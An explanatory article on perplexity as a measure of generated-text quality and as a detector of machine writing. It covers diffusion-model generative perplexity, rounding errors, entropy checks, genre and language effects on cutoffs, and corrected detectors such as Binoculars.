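Researchers working on diffusion language models have tested perplexity as a quality score more thoroughly than those in any other field. A diffusion model starts with a sequence of masked or random tokens and refines many positions at once over a series of steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. Researchers usually cannot calculate the exact probability that a diffusion model would produce a given text, so they cannot grade it by its perplexity on human writing. Instead, they have it generate text and measure that text's perplexity under another model, usually GPT-2 Large. They call this generative perplexity and treat lower values as better.

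People use this same calculation to test whether a text looks human, so the score is again the sum of entropy and distance. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) point out that a generator can therefore improve its score by producing less varied text. The generator with the best possible score would always produce the text to which GPT-2 Large assigns the highest probability. It would score better than a generator that reproduced GPT-2 Large's probabilities exactly.

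The best-known case of an artificially low score came from rounding error. Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models could beat left-to-right models on generative perplexity if they took enough sampling steps. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024), Zheng, Chen and colleagues saw the score fall below 15 at around 50,000 steps, but the generated text contained passages consisting largely of the word "lane".

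To draw a token at random, the software adds a random number to each candidate's log-probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. In theory these random numbers have no upper limit, but they cannot exceed about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. An unlikely candidate needs a very large random number to be picked, so the 32-bit limit makes unlikely candidates come up less often than they should, much as lowering the temperature would. The error matters more when a diffusion model takes many small steps, because most positions stay masked at each step and every actual word is therefore an unlikely candidate.

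In a test with eight samples per version, generative perplexity was 31.24 with 32-bit sampling and 126.11 with 64-bit sampling. When Zheng and colleagues kept the 64-bit arithmetic but imposed the 32-bit limit, the score fell to 28.64, which confirmed that the limit caused the low scores. In their wider comparison, the corrected diffusion models scored around 100 and comparable left-to-right models scored below 40, so the diffusion models' apparent lead had come from the numerical error. Later papers have adjusted for it. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports scores at both precisions, and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses 64-bit values throughout its sampling.

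Repetition lowers the score even without rounding error. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) found that discarding more of the unlikely tokens during sampling made the samples repetitive and their generative perplexity suspiciously low. It recommends scoring with a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, although that model's scores were also somewhat misleading.

**Why papers report entropy as well.** To catch repetition, researchers now commonly publish a second number, which they usually call entropy. It differs from the entropy of a source in the theory above. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) defines it as the entropy of token frequencies within one generated text:

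H = −Σ p̂(v) log p̂(v)

Here p̂(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are token v. A text that repeats one token scores zero, and a text that uses 400 different tokens equally often scores about 6.0 with natural logarithms. In the experiment by Zheng and co-authors, the score was 5.17 with the rounding error and 5.66 without it. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages shared on Reddit, and found that most human texts score between 5.2 and 5.7.

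Checking token-frequency entropy catches extreme repetition but misses smaller losses of variety. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports generative perplexities of 11.40 and 10.85 in two settings, well below the roughly 17 for human web text. The entropies were 5.23 and 5.22, just inside the human range, but the output had moved further from human text on MAUVE, a measure that compares whole collections of texts.

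Pynadath and his co-authors explain why small changes in a generator's entropy matter. If the distance from the scoring model stays the same, a drop of 0.3 nats per token in entropy divides generative perplexity by e^0.3, or about 1.35. They reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by changing the temperatures slightly, while keeping token-frequency entropies at plausible levels. They therefore recommend testing each model at many temperatures and comparing models at equal entropy. In their comparison, the model Duo did best at human-like entropy, and the model CANDI did best at human-like perplexity.

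Their method assumes that token-frequency entropy ranks generators in the same order as their true entropy. Two later papers proved that this assumption can fail badly. If each possible text is plotted as a point, with log-perplexity on one axis and token-frequency entropy on the other, a generator's average scores are a weighted average of the points for its texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows that, for texts of equal length, a program with only three different outputs can exactly reproduce the averages of any generator. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that two outputs are enough to reach the best attainable combinations. A program that produced only two documents, both fluent and varied in vocabulary, could therefore rank first in such a comparison.

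That result matters more for judging a generator than for judging a single text, because each of the two documents could be good prose, and a reader who saw only one could not notice the repetition.

Franca and Tong found that nonsense can get a human-like score, a problem that also affects single texts. They built four simple generators that needed no training and wrote nonsense. One of them, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". The table compares it with human text from OpenWebText and with several trained models, all scored by GPT-2 Large on texts of 1,024 tokens. The reader ratings work like chess ratings, so higher is better.

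| Source | Generative perplexity | Token-frequency entropy | Reader rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1,555 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 1,459 |
| Periodic-400 (nonsense) | 19.6 | 5.93 | not rated |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 1,594 |
| ELF-M (diffusion) | 22.0 | 5.20 | 1,628 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 1,511 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 1,406 |

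The nonsense list scores almost the same as human text because its first 400 tokens are very hard to predict and the remaining 624, which repeat the same sequence, are easy. If the model predicted the repeats with certainty, the first 400 tokens would need a perplexity of about 2,000 to produce the overall score of 19.6. A middling average can therefore hide one stretch that is far too unpredictable and another that is far too predictable. Looking at the surprisal of each token would show both stretches.

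The list's token-frequency entropy is higher than that of human text, so the usual check does not catch it. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports a third number, the proportion of four-word sequences that recur, and marks results with an entropy below 5 as lacking diversity. Counting repeated sequences would expose the cycling list, but not necessarily the generator that Franca and Tong call Phrase bank. Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from real text and scores 60.7, which is better than several trained diffusion models.

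The reader ratings come from nine people who compared a total of 300 pairs of 35-word openings. With so few comparisons per model, small differences between ratings are unreliable, and the two models rated above human text may not be better. Franca and Tong recommend replacing generative perplexity with the judgments of a large language model, partly because their preferred judge agreed with the readers' ranking of the 12 trained models (a rank correlation of 0.67). But in their published figures, generative perplexity correlates with the readers' ranking almost equally well, at about 0.66. The perplexity and reader rankings differ most clearly on CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but came ninth with readers.

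Perplexity carried information about quality when the texts came from models trained to imitate human writing. It failed on nonsense generators built to exploit it, whereas three of the four language-model judges ranked every one of these generators below every trained model.

Diffusion models also weaken the link between low perplexity and machine writing. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared abstracts written or rephrased by LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with those of a left-to-right Llama model, and reported that LLaDA's had more human-like perplexity and burstiness. Text from a diffusion model can also have a perplexity far above the human value, as the small diffusion models in the table show.

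### What instruction training changes

Holtzman and his co-authors used a base model in their experiments, and a base model's output varies a great deal with the decoding rule. Chat assistants are less sensitive to it. In their work on the branching factor, Yang and colleagues found that tuning strongly concentrates a model's probabilities and that the decoding rule makes less difference to tuned models. If only one or two tokens are plausible at a given point, greedy decoding, top-k and nucleus sampling will mostly pick the same ones.

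Their experiments also suggest that tuning draws on predictable ways of writing that the base model had already learned. When they gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, its branching factor dropped quickly. They propose that tuning steers a model towards words such as "Sure", after which the answer has few likely continuations. If so, the first words of a reply would affect its perplexity beyond their own small contribution to the average.

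Instruction tuning can make a model's answers much less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and for 28.5% with the tuned one. This measures variety between answers, so it does not directly give the perplexity of any single answer.

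Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier comparisons neglected length, which matters because tuned models tend to write longer answers and uncertainty per token changes as an answer goes on. Across sentence completion, mathematics, programming and stories, they confirmed that tuning generally lowers uncertainty per token, by an amount that depended heavily on the task. Longer answers from base models tended to be more predictable per token, but tuning usually weakened or reversed this pattern. A single figure for the effect of tuning would therefore be misleading, and a fair comparison needs texts of similar length on similar tasks.

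Experiments on editing show that the amount of human material in a text matters too. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models either edit human texts or write new ones from a short description. Each model then scored the results itself. The texts were film reviews, news articles, encyclopedia entries and scientific abstracts, with 1,000 human examples of each.

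| Scoring and generating model | Human text | Machine-edited human text | New machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.12 | 35.20 | 22.87 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 3 billion parameters | 17.67 | 7.99 | 4.17 |

With the Llama model, human text had more than four times the perplexity of new machine text, and edited text fell in between. With GPT-2, the ratio was only about 1.5, and editing made no difference on average. Llama is also much larger and newer than GPT-2, so instruction training alone can't be assumed to explain the contrast. The results also varied widely by type of text. With Llama, perplexity on news articles was 12.84 for human text and 8.21 for new machine text, though the prompts for the new articles already contained a human-written summary. On film reviews, the figures were 28.02 and 2.93.

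These numbers come from scoring each model's text with the model itself, so they do not show how the text would score under a neutral model. Tuning lowers the score under a neutral model only if it reduces the tuned model's entropy by more than it increases that model's distance from the neutral one.

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trained a single detector on human writing and the output of eight model variants, using how surprisal varies through each text. The detector correctly classified 97.33% of texts in the test on the base model and all of them in the tests on models trained on human preferences or trained to reason at length. Base-model text was thus only slightly harder to tell from human writing.

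## Typical values measured in human and model text

Under GPT-2, published average perplexities range from about 23 to about 50 for human English prose and from about 9 to about 41 for machine text. Machine text usually scores lower than human text in the same study, but the ranges overlap heavily across studies because genre, scoring model and averaging method also affect the score.

### Published values

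*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) used GPT-2 to score 200 samples from M4, a public collection of human and machine texts that covers how-to guides, Wikipedia, Reddit, research abstracts and peer reviews. Most of the machine text in the sample comes from Bloomz, an open model from 2022. *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff, 2023) compared ChatGPT texts with Wikipedia excerpts on the same 100 school topics. It averaged the perplexities of individual sentences, which tends to give higher values than scoring a whole text. Its figures of about 25 and 50 are where the scores cluster, not exact means.

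*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the largest of these collections, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3). It contains about 81,000 human answers and 44,000 ChatGPT answers to about 37,000 questions in English and Chinese. The paper presents the perplexities as distribution curves.

Two studies cover newer models. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models from 2025 write whole books. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models from early 2026 rewrite 300 personal narratives averaging 244 words, asking them to improve each story while preserving its meaning.

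For other languages, Al Ali and colleagues studied Czech, and *GePpeTto Carves Italian into a Language Model* (2020) tested an Italian version of GPT-2 on human text. The table leaves out results from generators that scored their own output, as in most of the decoding experiments. SD is the standard deviation, and the published log-perplexity for the Czech texts is in brackets.

| Source and date | Scoring model | Text and language | Human | Machine | Generating model |
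|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creanga and Dinu, October 2026 | GPT-2 | Mixed web and academic, English | 40.0 (SD 19.3) | 30.2 (SD 12.2) | Mostly Bloomz |
| Mindner and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, mean over sentences | Encyclopedia topics, English | about 50 | about 25 | ChatGPT |
| Guo and colleagues, January 2023 | GPT-2 small and a Chinese GPT-2 | Answers to questions, English and Chinese | Long upper tail | Concentrated at low values | ChatGPT |
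| Paneru, April 2026 | GPT-2 | Short passages, English | 23.69 | 9.03 | Mistral-7B, rewriting |
| van Nuenen, April 2026 | GPT-2 small | Personal narratives, English | 22.8 | 17.7 | GPT-5.4, rewriting |
| | | | | 20.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting |
| | | | | 21.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewriting |
| Shetty and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-2 Large | Books, English | 31.36 | 18.89 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
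| | | | | 22.10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| | | | | 31.67 | GPT-5.1 |
| | | | | 40.59 | GPT-4.1 |
| Al Ali and colleagues, February 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | Czech National Corpus | 27.1 (3.30) | 8.5 (2.14) | GPT-4o |
| | | Online news, Czech | 16.8 (2.82) | 6.6 (1.89) | GPT-4o |
| | | Wikipedia, Czech | 11.0 (2.4) | 5.3 (1.67) | GPT-4o |
| | | Thesis abstracts, Czech | 10.4 (2.34) | – | – |
| *GePpeTto Carves Italian into a Language Model*, 2020 | Italian GPT-2 | News, Italian | 45.39 | – | – |

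### Converting and averaging the scores

Converting log-perplexity to perplexity requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Al Ali and colleagues write "log" without a base, but they define perplexity as the exponential of log-perplexity, which implies natural logarithms. If the base were 2, human corpus text would have a perplexity of 9.8 instead of 27.1.

The values Shetty and colleagues report for books must be perplexities, although they describe them as average negative log-likelihoods, which would make them log-perplexities. A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would average only 10.8 nats, and the reported value for human books is 31.36.

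The converted Czech figures are geometric means of perplexity, because each is the exponential of a mean logarithm. A geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal. For example, two texts with perplexities of 10 and 40 have an ordinary mean of 25, but the mean of their natural logarithms is 3.00, and exp(3.00) is 20.

If log-perplexities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the exponential of their mean is the median perplexity, and the mean perplexity is larger by a factor of exp(σ²/2). For human corpus text (σ = 0.27), the median would be 27.1 and the mean about 28.1. For online news (σ = 0.36), the median would be 16.8 and the mean about 17.9. These gaps between median and mean are small compared with the differences between genres.

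Researchers can also calculate one perplexity for all the tokens in a collection, which gives long texts more weight and can change how collections compare. *Dreams Are More "Predictable" Than You Think* (2023) found that dream reports and Wikipedia articles were about equally predictable when GPT-2 scored whole collections, but that dream reports had lower and less varied perplexities than the articles when it scored each text separately.

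### Why no single cutoff works

In the Czech study, genre affects the log-perplexity of human text about as much as whether a human or GPT-4o wrote the text. Human thesis abstracts score 0.96 lower than human corpus text. GPT-4o text scores lower than human text by 1.16 for corpus text, 0.93 for news and 0.73 for Wikipedia. These differences correspond to a reduction in perplexity by a factor of 2.6 for genre and 2.1 to 3.2 for authorship.

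A cutoff halfway between human and GPT-4o corpus text would be a log-perplexity of 2.72 (a perplexity of 15.2). If log-perplexities follow a bell curve, as they roughly do in this study, this cutoff would miss only about 2% of the GPT-4o corpus texts. The next table shows how it would classify human writing.

| Human text | Mean log-perplexity | SD | Share below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech National Corpus | 3.30 | 0.27 | 2% |
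| Online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Wikipedia | 2.4 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Thesis abstracts | 2.34 | 0.36 | 85% |

The perplexity cutoff works very well on the genre it was chosen for, but it labels most human encyclopedia articles and thesis abstracts as machine-written. Using a new midpoint for each genre gives cutoffs of about 10.5 for news and 7.7 for Wikipedia, which would still mislabel about 10% of human news articles and 11% of human Wikipedia articles.

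Perplexity varies by genre partly because of the scoring model's training data. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia and online news score low because the Llama model was trained on such text. Texts from the Czech National Corpus have about 60% higher perplexity than online news, even though they also come mostly from newspapers and magazines. Style also affects perplexity. The Italian model gave legal documents lower perplexity than news, and forum comments especially high perplexity. *GePpeTto Carves Italian into a Language Model* attributes the lower perplexity of legal documents to their more fixed style.

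English text shows the same problem under GPT-2. The human narratives have an average perplexity of 22.8, below the 30.2 of M4's machine text. A cutoff of 35 would classify the average human narrative and the average human book as machine text, and the average GPT-4.1 book as human. The studies used different sizes of GPT-2 and different text lengths, so part of the variation in perplexity comes from the method. For the same reason, a cutoff taken from a published paper may not suit a different model size or text length.

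*AI vs. Human* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a perplexity cutoff of 2.6 for scientific abstracts but 4.6 for encyclopedia-style descriptions of technical terms. These values are not comparable with GPT-2's because the scoring model was SciBERT, which learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

Poetry can have much higher perplexity than the prose in the table, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) reports perplexities of 58.74 for GPT-4o's imitations of Walt Whitman's poems, 69.16 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 83.47 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Only the GPT-4o and Gemini imitations had significantly lower perplexity than Whitman's own poems.

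### How far human and machine scores overlap

The number of texts a perplexity cutoff would misclassify depends on the shapes of the human and model distributions, not just their averages. In HC3, ChatGPT's answers are concentrated at low perplexities, while human answers have a long tail of high ones. This holds for both whole answers and single sentences. The long tail raises the human average, so the gap between the averages can be larger than the gap between typical human and machine texts.

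Guo and colleagues attribute the tail of high perplexity scores in human text to the variety of human expression, such as metaphors and unusual word choices. Length is another possible cause, since short texts tend to score higher. On the English general-knowledge questions, human answers average 35 words and ChatGPT's average 132. On the medical questions, the averages are 93 and 210. The human answers also contain slang and abbreviations such as "TL;DR", which are hard to predict but not especially creative.

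The M4 figures include standard deviations, so one can estimate how much the human and machine perplexities overlap. The averages, 40.0 and 30.2, differ by about half the standard deviation of the human texts. The table below shows the effect of a cutoff of 35, roughly halfway between the averages, first assuming that perplexity follows a bell curve and then assuming that its logarithm does, which gives perplexity a long upper tail. The overlap is the area that the human and machine curves share, and it would be 100% if they were identical.

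| Assumed shape | Human texts labelled machine | Machine texts labelled human | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve for perplexity | 40% | 35% | 69% |
| Bell curve for log-perplexity | 47% | 28% | 76% |

A bell curve is a more realistic assumption for log-perplexity than for perplexity. A bell curve for perplexity would put about 2% of human texts below 1, the lowest possible value. It also doesn't fit the long tail found in HC3 or the roughly bell-shaped log-perplexities found in Czech.

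With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the cutoff would classify about 62% or 63% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. No single cutoff would classify more than about 65% correctly under either assumption. A stricter cutoff that mislabelled only 5% of human texts would identify 4% of machine texts under the first assumption and 10% under the second.

Mixing genres probably adds to this overlap. M4 combines Reddit posts with research abstracts, so some of the human standard deviation of 19.3 may reflect differences between genres. In the Czech corpus, the human and GPT-4o curves overlap by only about 4%. That study also used a newer scoring model and longer samples, excluded the first 50 tokens from the average, and generated its text with a chat assistant at a temperature of 0.7. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

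### Values for newer models

Most of these studies used older generators, such as Bloomz, GPT-3, the 2023 version of ChatGPT and GPT-4o. Only Shetty et al. and van Nuenen give average perplexities for text from 2025 or 2026 models. Neither covers the most common case, a short text that a current model writes from scratch.

Typical perplexity varies widely among the newer models' books. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 18.89 and GPT-4.1 averages 40.59, more than twice as high, although both outlined each book and then wrote it in segments. Seven of the ten models score below the human average of 31.36, while GPT-5.1 (31.67) and GLM-4.6 (33.06) score slightly above it. A test that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing would, on average, rate GPT-4.1's books as more human than the human-written ones.

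Several features of the experiment may have raised the machine scores. The models sampled at a temperature of 1 from all possible tokens, without the restrictions that usually make text more predictable. Their prompts included passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, which could have led them towards less modern prose. The researchers also removed non-ASCII characters, such as curly apostrophes and long dashes, from the machine-written books. A word such as "don't" would be harder to predict without its apostrophe.

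In van Nuenen's experiment, all three models lowered the perplexity of human narratives, GPT-5.4 by about 23%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by under 5%. Small changes are plausible when a model starts from human text, because much of the content and wording may remain. Mindner and colleagues found a clear drop in text that ChatGPT wrote from scratch, but not in text it had rephrased. Ma and colleagues found similar perplexity distributions for human abstracts and abstracts that GPT-3 had polished.

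In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) used the base version of Llama 3 8B to score 100 short stories by humans and 100 written from scratch by five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They analyzed how perplexity related to readers' ratings, but did not establish a typical perplexity for human or model stories. Readers rated more predictable stories slightly higher, but the strongest correlation was only −0.23, for how effective a story was.

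### Predictable text that compresses poorly

Creanga and Dinu also compressed the M4 texts with gzip, a common file-compression program, and divided the compressed size by the original size. A higher ratio means that a text compresses less well. The ratio averaged 0.541 for human texts and 0.587 for machine texts, so the machine texts were harder to compress, even though they were easier for GPT-2 to predict.

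These results can both be true because gzip and GPT-2 use different information. Gzip replaces a string with a short reference if the same string appeared earlier in the file, and it gives common symbols shorter codes. It has no built-in information about English, whereas GPT-2 has learned from millions of web pages which words tend to follow one another. If "on the other hand" appears once in a text, GPT-2 can predict "hand" easily, but gzip has no earlier copy to reference. A text full of different stock phrases, each used once, would therefore be predictable to GPT-2 but compress poorly with gzip.

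Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose safe, probable continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people do. They divided the number of different verbs in a text by its total number of verbs, and found averages of 0.76 for machine text and 0.57 for human text.

Length may explain part of both differences. The human texts contained about 62 verbs on average and the machine texts about 50, so the human texts were probably longer. In a longer text, gzip has more earlier strings to reuse and the writer has more chances to repeat a verb. But length cannot explain everything, because when the researchers asked Mistral-7B to write in different styles, its explanations for a five-year-old were the shortest texts and still had the least varied verbs.

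The rewritten narratives are better evidence for the explanation because the comparison is between versions of the same stories. Rewriting made the vocabulary more varied, on a measure designed to depend little on text length, but lowered GPT-2 perplexity. Van Nuenen describes the rewritten text as combining varied words in conventional ways.

The HC3 vocabulary counts cover a whole collection of answers, while the M4 and narrative measures count variety within each text, so HC3 doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about vocabulary. Guo and colleagues took one human answer and one ChatGPT answer to each English question. The human answers contained 79,157 different words in total and ChatGPT's contained 66,622, even though ChatGPT's answers were longer. A model can avoid repeating itself within an answer and still use much the same vocabulary in thousands of answers. Many different people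 wrote the human answers, which also widens their combined vocabulary.

The M4 pattern does not hold for whole books. Shetty and colleagues measured compression as original size divided by compressed size, so a higher number means better compression. Human books score 2.65, and eight of the ten models score higher, up to 2.96 for DeepSeek's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's books are both more predictable and more compressible than human ones. GLM-4.6's books are slightly less predictable than human ones but compress better, the reverse of the M4 result.

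## Tests of perplexity as a detector, and scores that correct for expected predictability

In tests on short English answers, a random text by ChatGPT or Mistral-7B has lower perplexity than a random human one about 91% of the time. Plain perplexity does worse as a detector when the prompt, language or genre makes a text unusually easy or hard to predict. Newer detectors therefore compare a text's surprisal with the surprisal expected in the same context. They find many more machine texts at the same false positive rate, but their results still depend on the scoring models, and they do considerably worse when a machine text includes a modest amount of human writing.

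### The plain test

A perplexity test labels a new text as machine-written if its perplexity under a chosen model falls below a cutoff. The test's developers pick the cutoff by scoring texts of known authorship with the same model.

The cutoff can be the value that labels the most texts correctly, or it can be set to give a chosen false positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the cutoff is the perplexity below which 5% of the human texts fall. The second method requires only human texts, but the rate will hold only for new texts of a similar kind.

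A fair test also needs texts that weren't used to choose the cutoff. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, compared seven detectors on nine combinations of dataset and generator. For each combination, they used 500 human texts and their machine counterparts to adjust the scores, another 500 to set the cutoffs and 2,000 for the test. They kept each human text in the same group as its machine counterparts, so no text in the test had a counterpart among those used for tuning.

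*Detecting the Machine*, the benchmark from March 2026, has the most detailed results for plain perplexity. Its machine texts are ChatGPT's answers from HC3 and Mistral-7B's answers to questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of its own, which largely removes the difference in length that complicates other results on HC3. They scored 9,242 HC3 texts and 5,716 ELI5 texts with five small models.

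| Scoring model | HC3 median, human | HC3 median, ChatGPT | HC3 AUROC | ELI5 median, human | ELI5 median, Mistral-7B | ELI5 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44.3 | 11.4 | 0.910 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 0.907 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 33.1 | 8.2 | 0.905 | 30.9 | 13.0 | 0.928 |
| GPT-2 XL | 26.4 | 6.4 | 0.892 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 46.5 | 11.2 | 0.917 | 42.0 | 19.0 | 0.897 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.8 | 6.4 | 0.900 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 0.926 |

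The gap between human and machine text remains large when the texts are matched for length, so length alone cannot explain it. Larger scoring models did slightly better on Mistral-7B's answers and slightly worse on ChatGPT's. At the best cutoff for each condition, the test labelled between 82% and 89% of texts correctly. These accuracies are a little high because the researchers picked the cutoffs using the same texts.

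The benchmark calls the direction of the gap a "polarity inversion". Its researchers first treated high perplexity as the sign of a machine, which put the test far below chance, with an AUROC of about 0.09. Reversing the scores raised it to about 0.91. The reversal corrects the study's starting assumption and is not a new finding about language models, because GPTZero had treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing since 2023. The results cover only English answers to questions, by two generators that are now old.

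The same benchmark included a classifier trained on more than 60 features of style, including the average and variation of perplexity across sentences. Its AUROC was above 0.99 when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, but fell to 0.863 when it was trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, and to 0.904 in the other direction. GPT-2 Small perplexity alone, with no training, did slightly better on both datasets. The variation in perplexity was among the classifier's most useful features, which gives burstiness some support, but only in combination with many other measurements.

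### Perplexity and trained detectors

A detector that never calculates perplexity can still make the same errors as a perplexity test. *MAGE* (2023) combines human texts from ten datasets, including news, stories, reviews and scientific abstracts, with texts by 27 models. The best detector in its tests was a Longformer language model that the researchers had trained further to label texts as human or machine. They also measured each text's perplexity with the original Longformer. Like SciBERT, Longformer fills in hidden words, so its perplexity values are not comparable with GPT-2's.

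The human texts that the detector mislabelled had a much lower average perplexity than those it labelled correctly. The machine texts it missed had a higher average than those it caught. This suggests that the detector had learned to treat predictability as a sign of machine writing, although it received no perplexity scores. A separate scoring model would have made the evidence stronger, since the detector and the scorer began as the same model.

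The detector also had the same trouble with cutoffs as a perplexity test. On genres missing from its training data, it mislabelled 62% of human texts as machine-written and missed only about 1% of machine texts. Its AUROC was still 0.93, so it ranked the texts well but its cutoff was badly placed. After the researchers reset the cutoff using 0.1% of the data from those genres, the detector correctly labelled 82.9% of human texts and 80.5% of machine texts.

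Adding a perplexity score may not help trained detectors if they already pick up predictability. For a detection contest, Keleş and Kutlu (2025), in *TurQUaz at GenAI Detection Task 1*, combined a trained classifier with word frequencies and then added perplexity under Llama 3.2 1B. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of machine texts a detector finds with the share of its machine labels that are right. Adding perplexity left F1 at 0.972 in the multilingual part of the contest and raised it from 0.973 to 0.974 in the English part.

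A detector with an F1 of 0.97 has little room to improve. On the contest's multilingual test set, which had a very different mix of languages, the entry reached only 0.64. Keleş and Kutlu did not report its score there without perplexity. Their result therefore shows that perplexity is redundant when a trained classifier already works well, but it does not show whether perplexity helps when the classifier fails.

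Their figures by language are a stronger reason for caution.

| Language | Median perplexity, human | Median perplexity, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.74 | 11.74 |
| Arabic | 21.08 | 15.29 |
| English | 19.29 | 9.71 |
| Bulgarian | 14.40 | 10.09 |
| Indonesian | 13.04 | 7.07 |
| German | 11.14 | 11.43 |
| Urdu | 9.17 | 3.51 |
| Russian | 8.27 | 11.39 |

Human and machine texts in German have nearly the same median perplexity, and in Russian the human texts are more predictable than the machine texts. The typical human text in Urdu also has a lower perplexity than the typical machine text in Chinese, so a single cutoff could not work for all these languages. The type of text may also differ between languages, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern comes from the language itself.

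### The missing prompt

Without the prompt, a perplexity test can err in both directions. The capybara request makes a chatbot's answer look surprising, while other requests lead people and machines alike to predictable answers. Hans and colleagues give the example of "1, 2, 3,", which almost anyone would continue with "4, 5, 6", so the low perplexity of that answer isn't evidence that a machine wrote it.

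Separating the effect of the request from the writer's choice of words requires an estimate of how surprising a typical continuation would be. A scoring model can provide this estimate, because the entropy of its prediction at each position is the expected surprisal there. If an odd subject makes the model's predictions less certain, expected surprisal rises along with actual surprisal.

The simplest correction subtracts one from the other. Li and colleagues call the result the entropy gap:

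entropy gap = log-perplexity − average entropy of the predictions

If the scoring model generated the text and is given the same prompt, the equipartition theorem implies that the gap approaches zero as the text gets longer, whether the subject is predictable or strange. The gap for human text need not be zero, because people do not choose their words by sampling from the model's probabilities.

Li and colleagues measured how much the difference between log-perplexity and average entropy improves detection when each generator scores its own text. At a target false positive rate of 5%, log-perplexity alone detected 62.6% of machine texts, average entropy alone detected 23.4%, and the difference detected 91.6%. The generators wrote Wikipedia-style passages, news and stories, each continuing about 30 tokens of human text.

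Li and colleagues also used a separate model, Falcon-7B, to score texts from RAID, a large benchmark with many generators and genres. When an edit had changed at most 5% of a text's tokens, log-perplexity detected 49.2% of machine texts and the entropy gap detected 66.6%. The correction therefore also helps when a separate model does the scoring, but less than when the generator does.

### Binoculars

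Binoculars makes a similar comparison with two related models, and it divides instead of subtracting. Let q be the probabilities of Falcon-7B-Instruct, which also supplies the log-perplexity, and p those of the base model Falcon-7B. In the standard version of Binoculars,

log cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ Σ p(v) log q(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the outer sum runs over the positions in the text. Cross-perplexity is therefore the average surprisal, under Falcon-7B-Instruct, of a next token sampled from Falcon-7B at each position. The two models must share a tokenizer so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

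A score of 1 means the text was exactly as surprising as Falcon-7B's own choices would have been. Hans and colleagues found an average of about 1 for human text, which makes sense because a base model learns to imitate human writing. Lower scores suggest that a machine wrote the text. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.901 because it gave the highest accuracy on a collection of reference texts.

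The capybara paragraph shows how dividing by log cross-perplexity helps. Hans and colleagues report a Binoculars score of 0.73 for it. Given its log-perplexity of 2.20, that implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The paragraph was surprising, but much less so than Falcon-7B's choices would have been in the same places, so Binoculars correctly labels it as machine-written.

The programming walkthrough *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* recalculates the score as 0.757 and reports 0.942 for a human-written passage about detection methods. A cutoff in the walkthrough's range of 0.85 to 0.9 classifies both correctly, but human-written text can score far lower if models have memorised it.

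The correction needs enough text to work. In the walkthrough, the first 100 characters of the capybara paragraph have a total surprisal of 98.9 nats and an expected total of 95.5, which gives a score of 1.04. A detector given only this opening would label it human. The cut-off word at the end raises the score, but even with the complete word it would be about 0.95.

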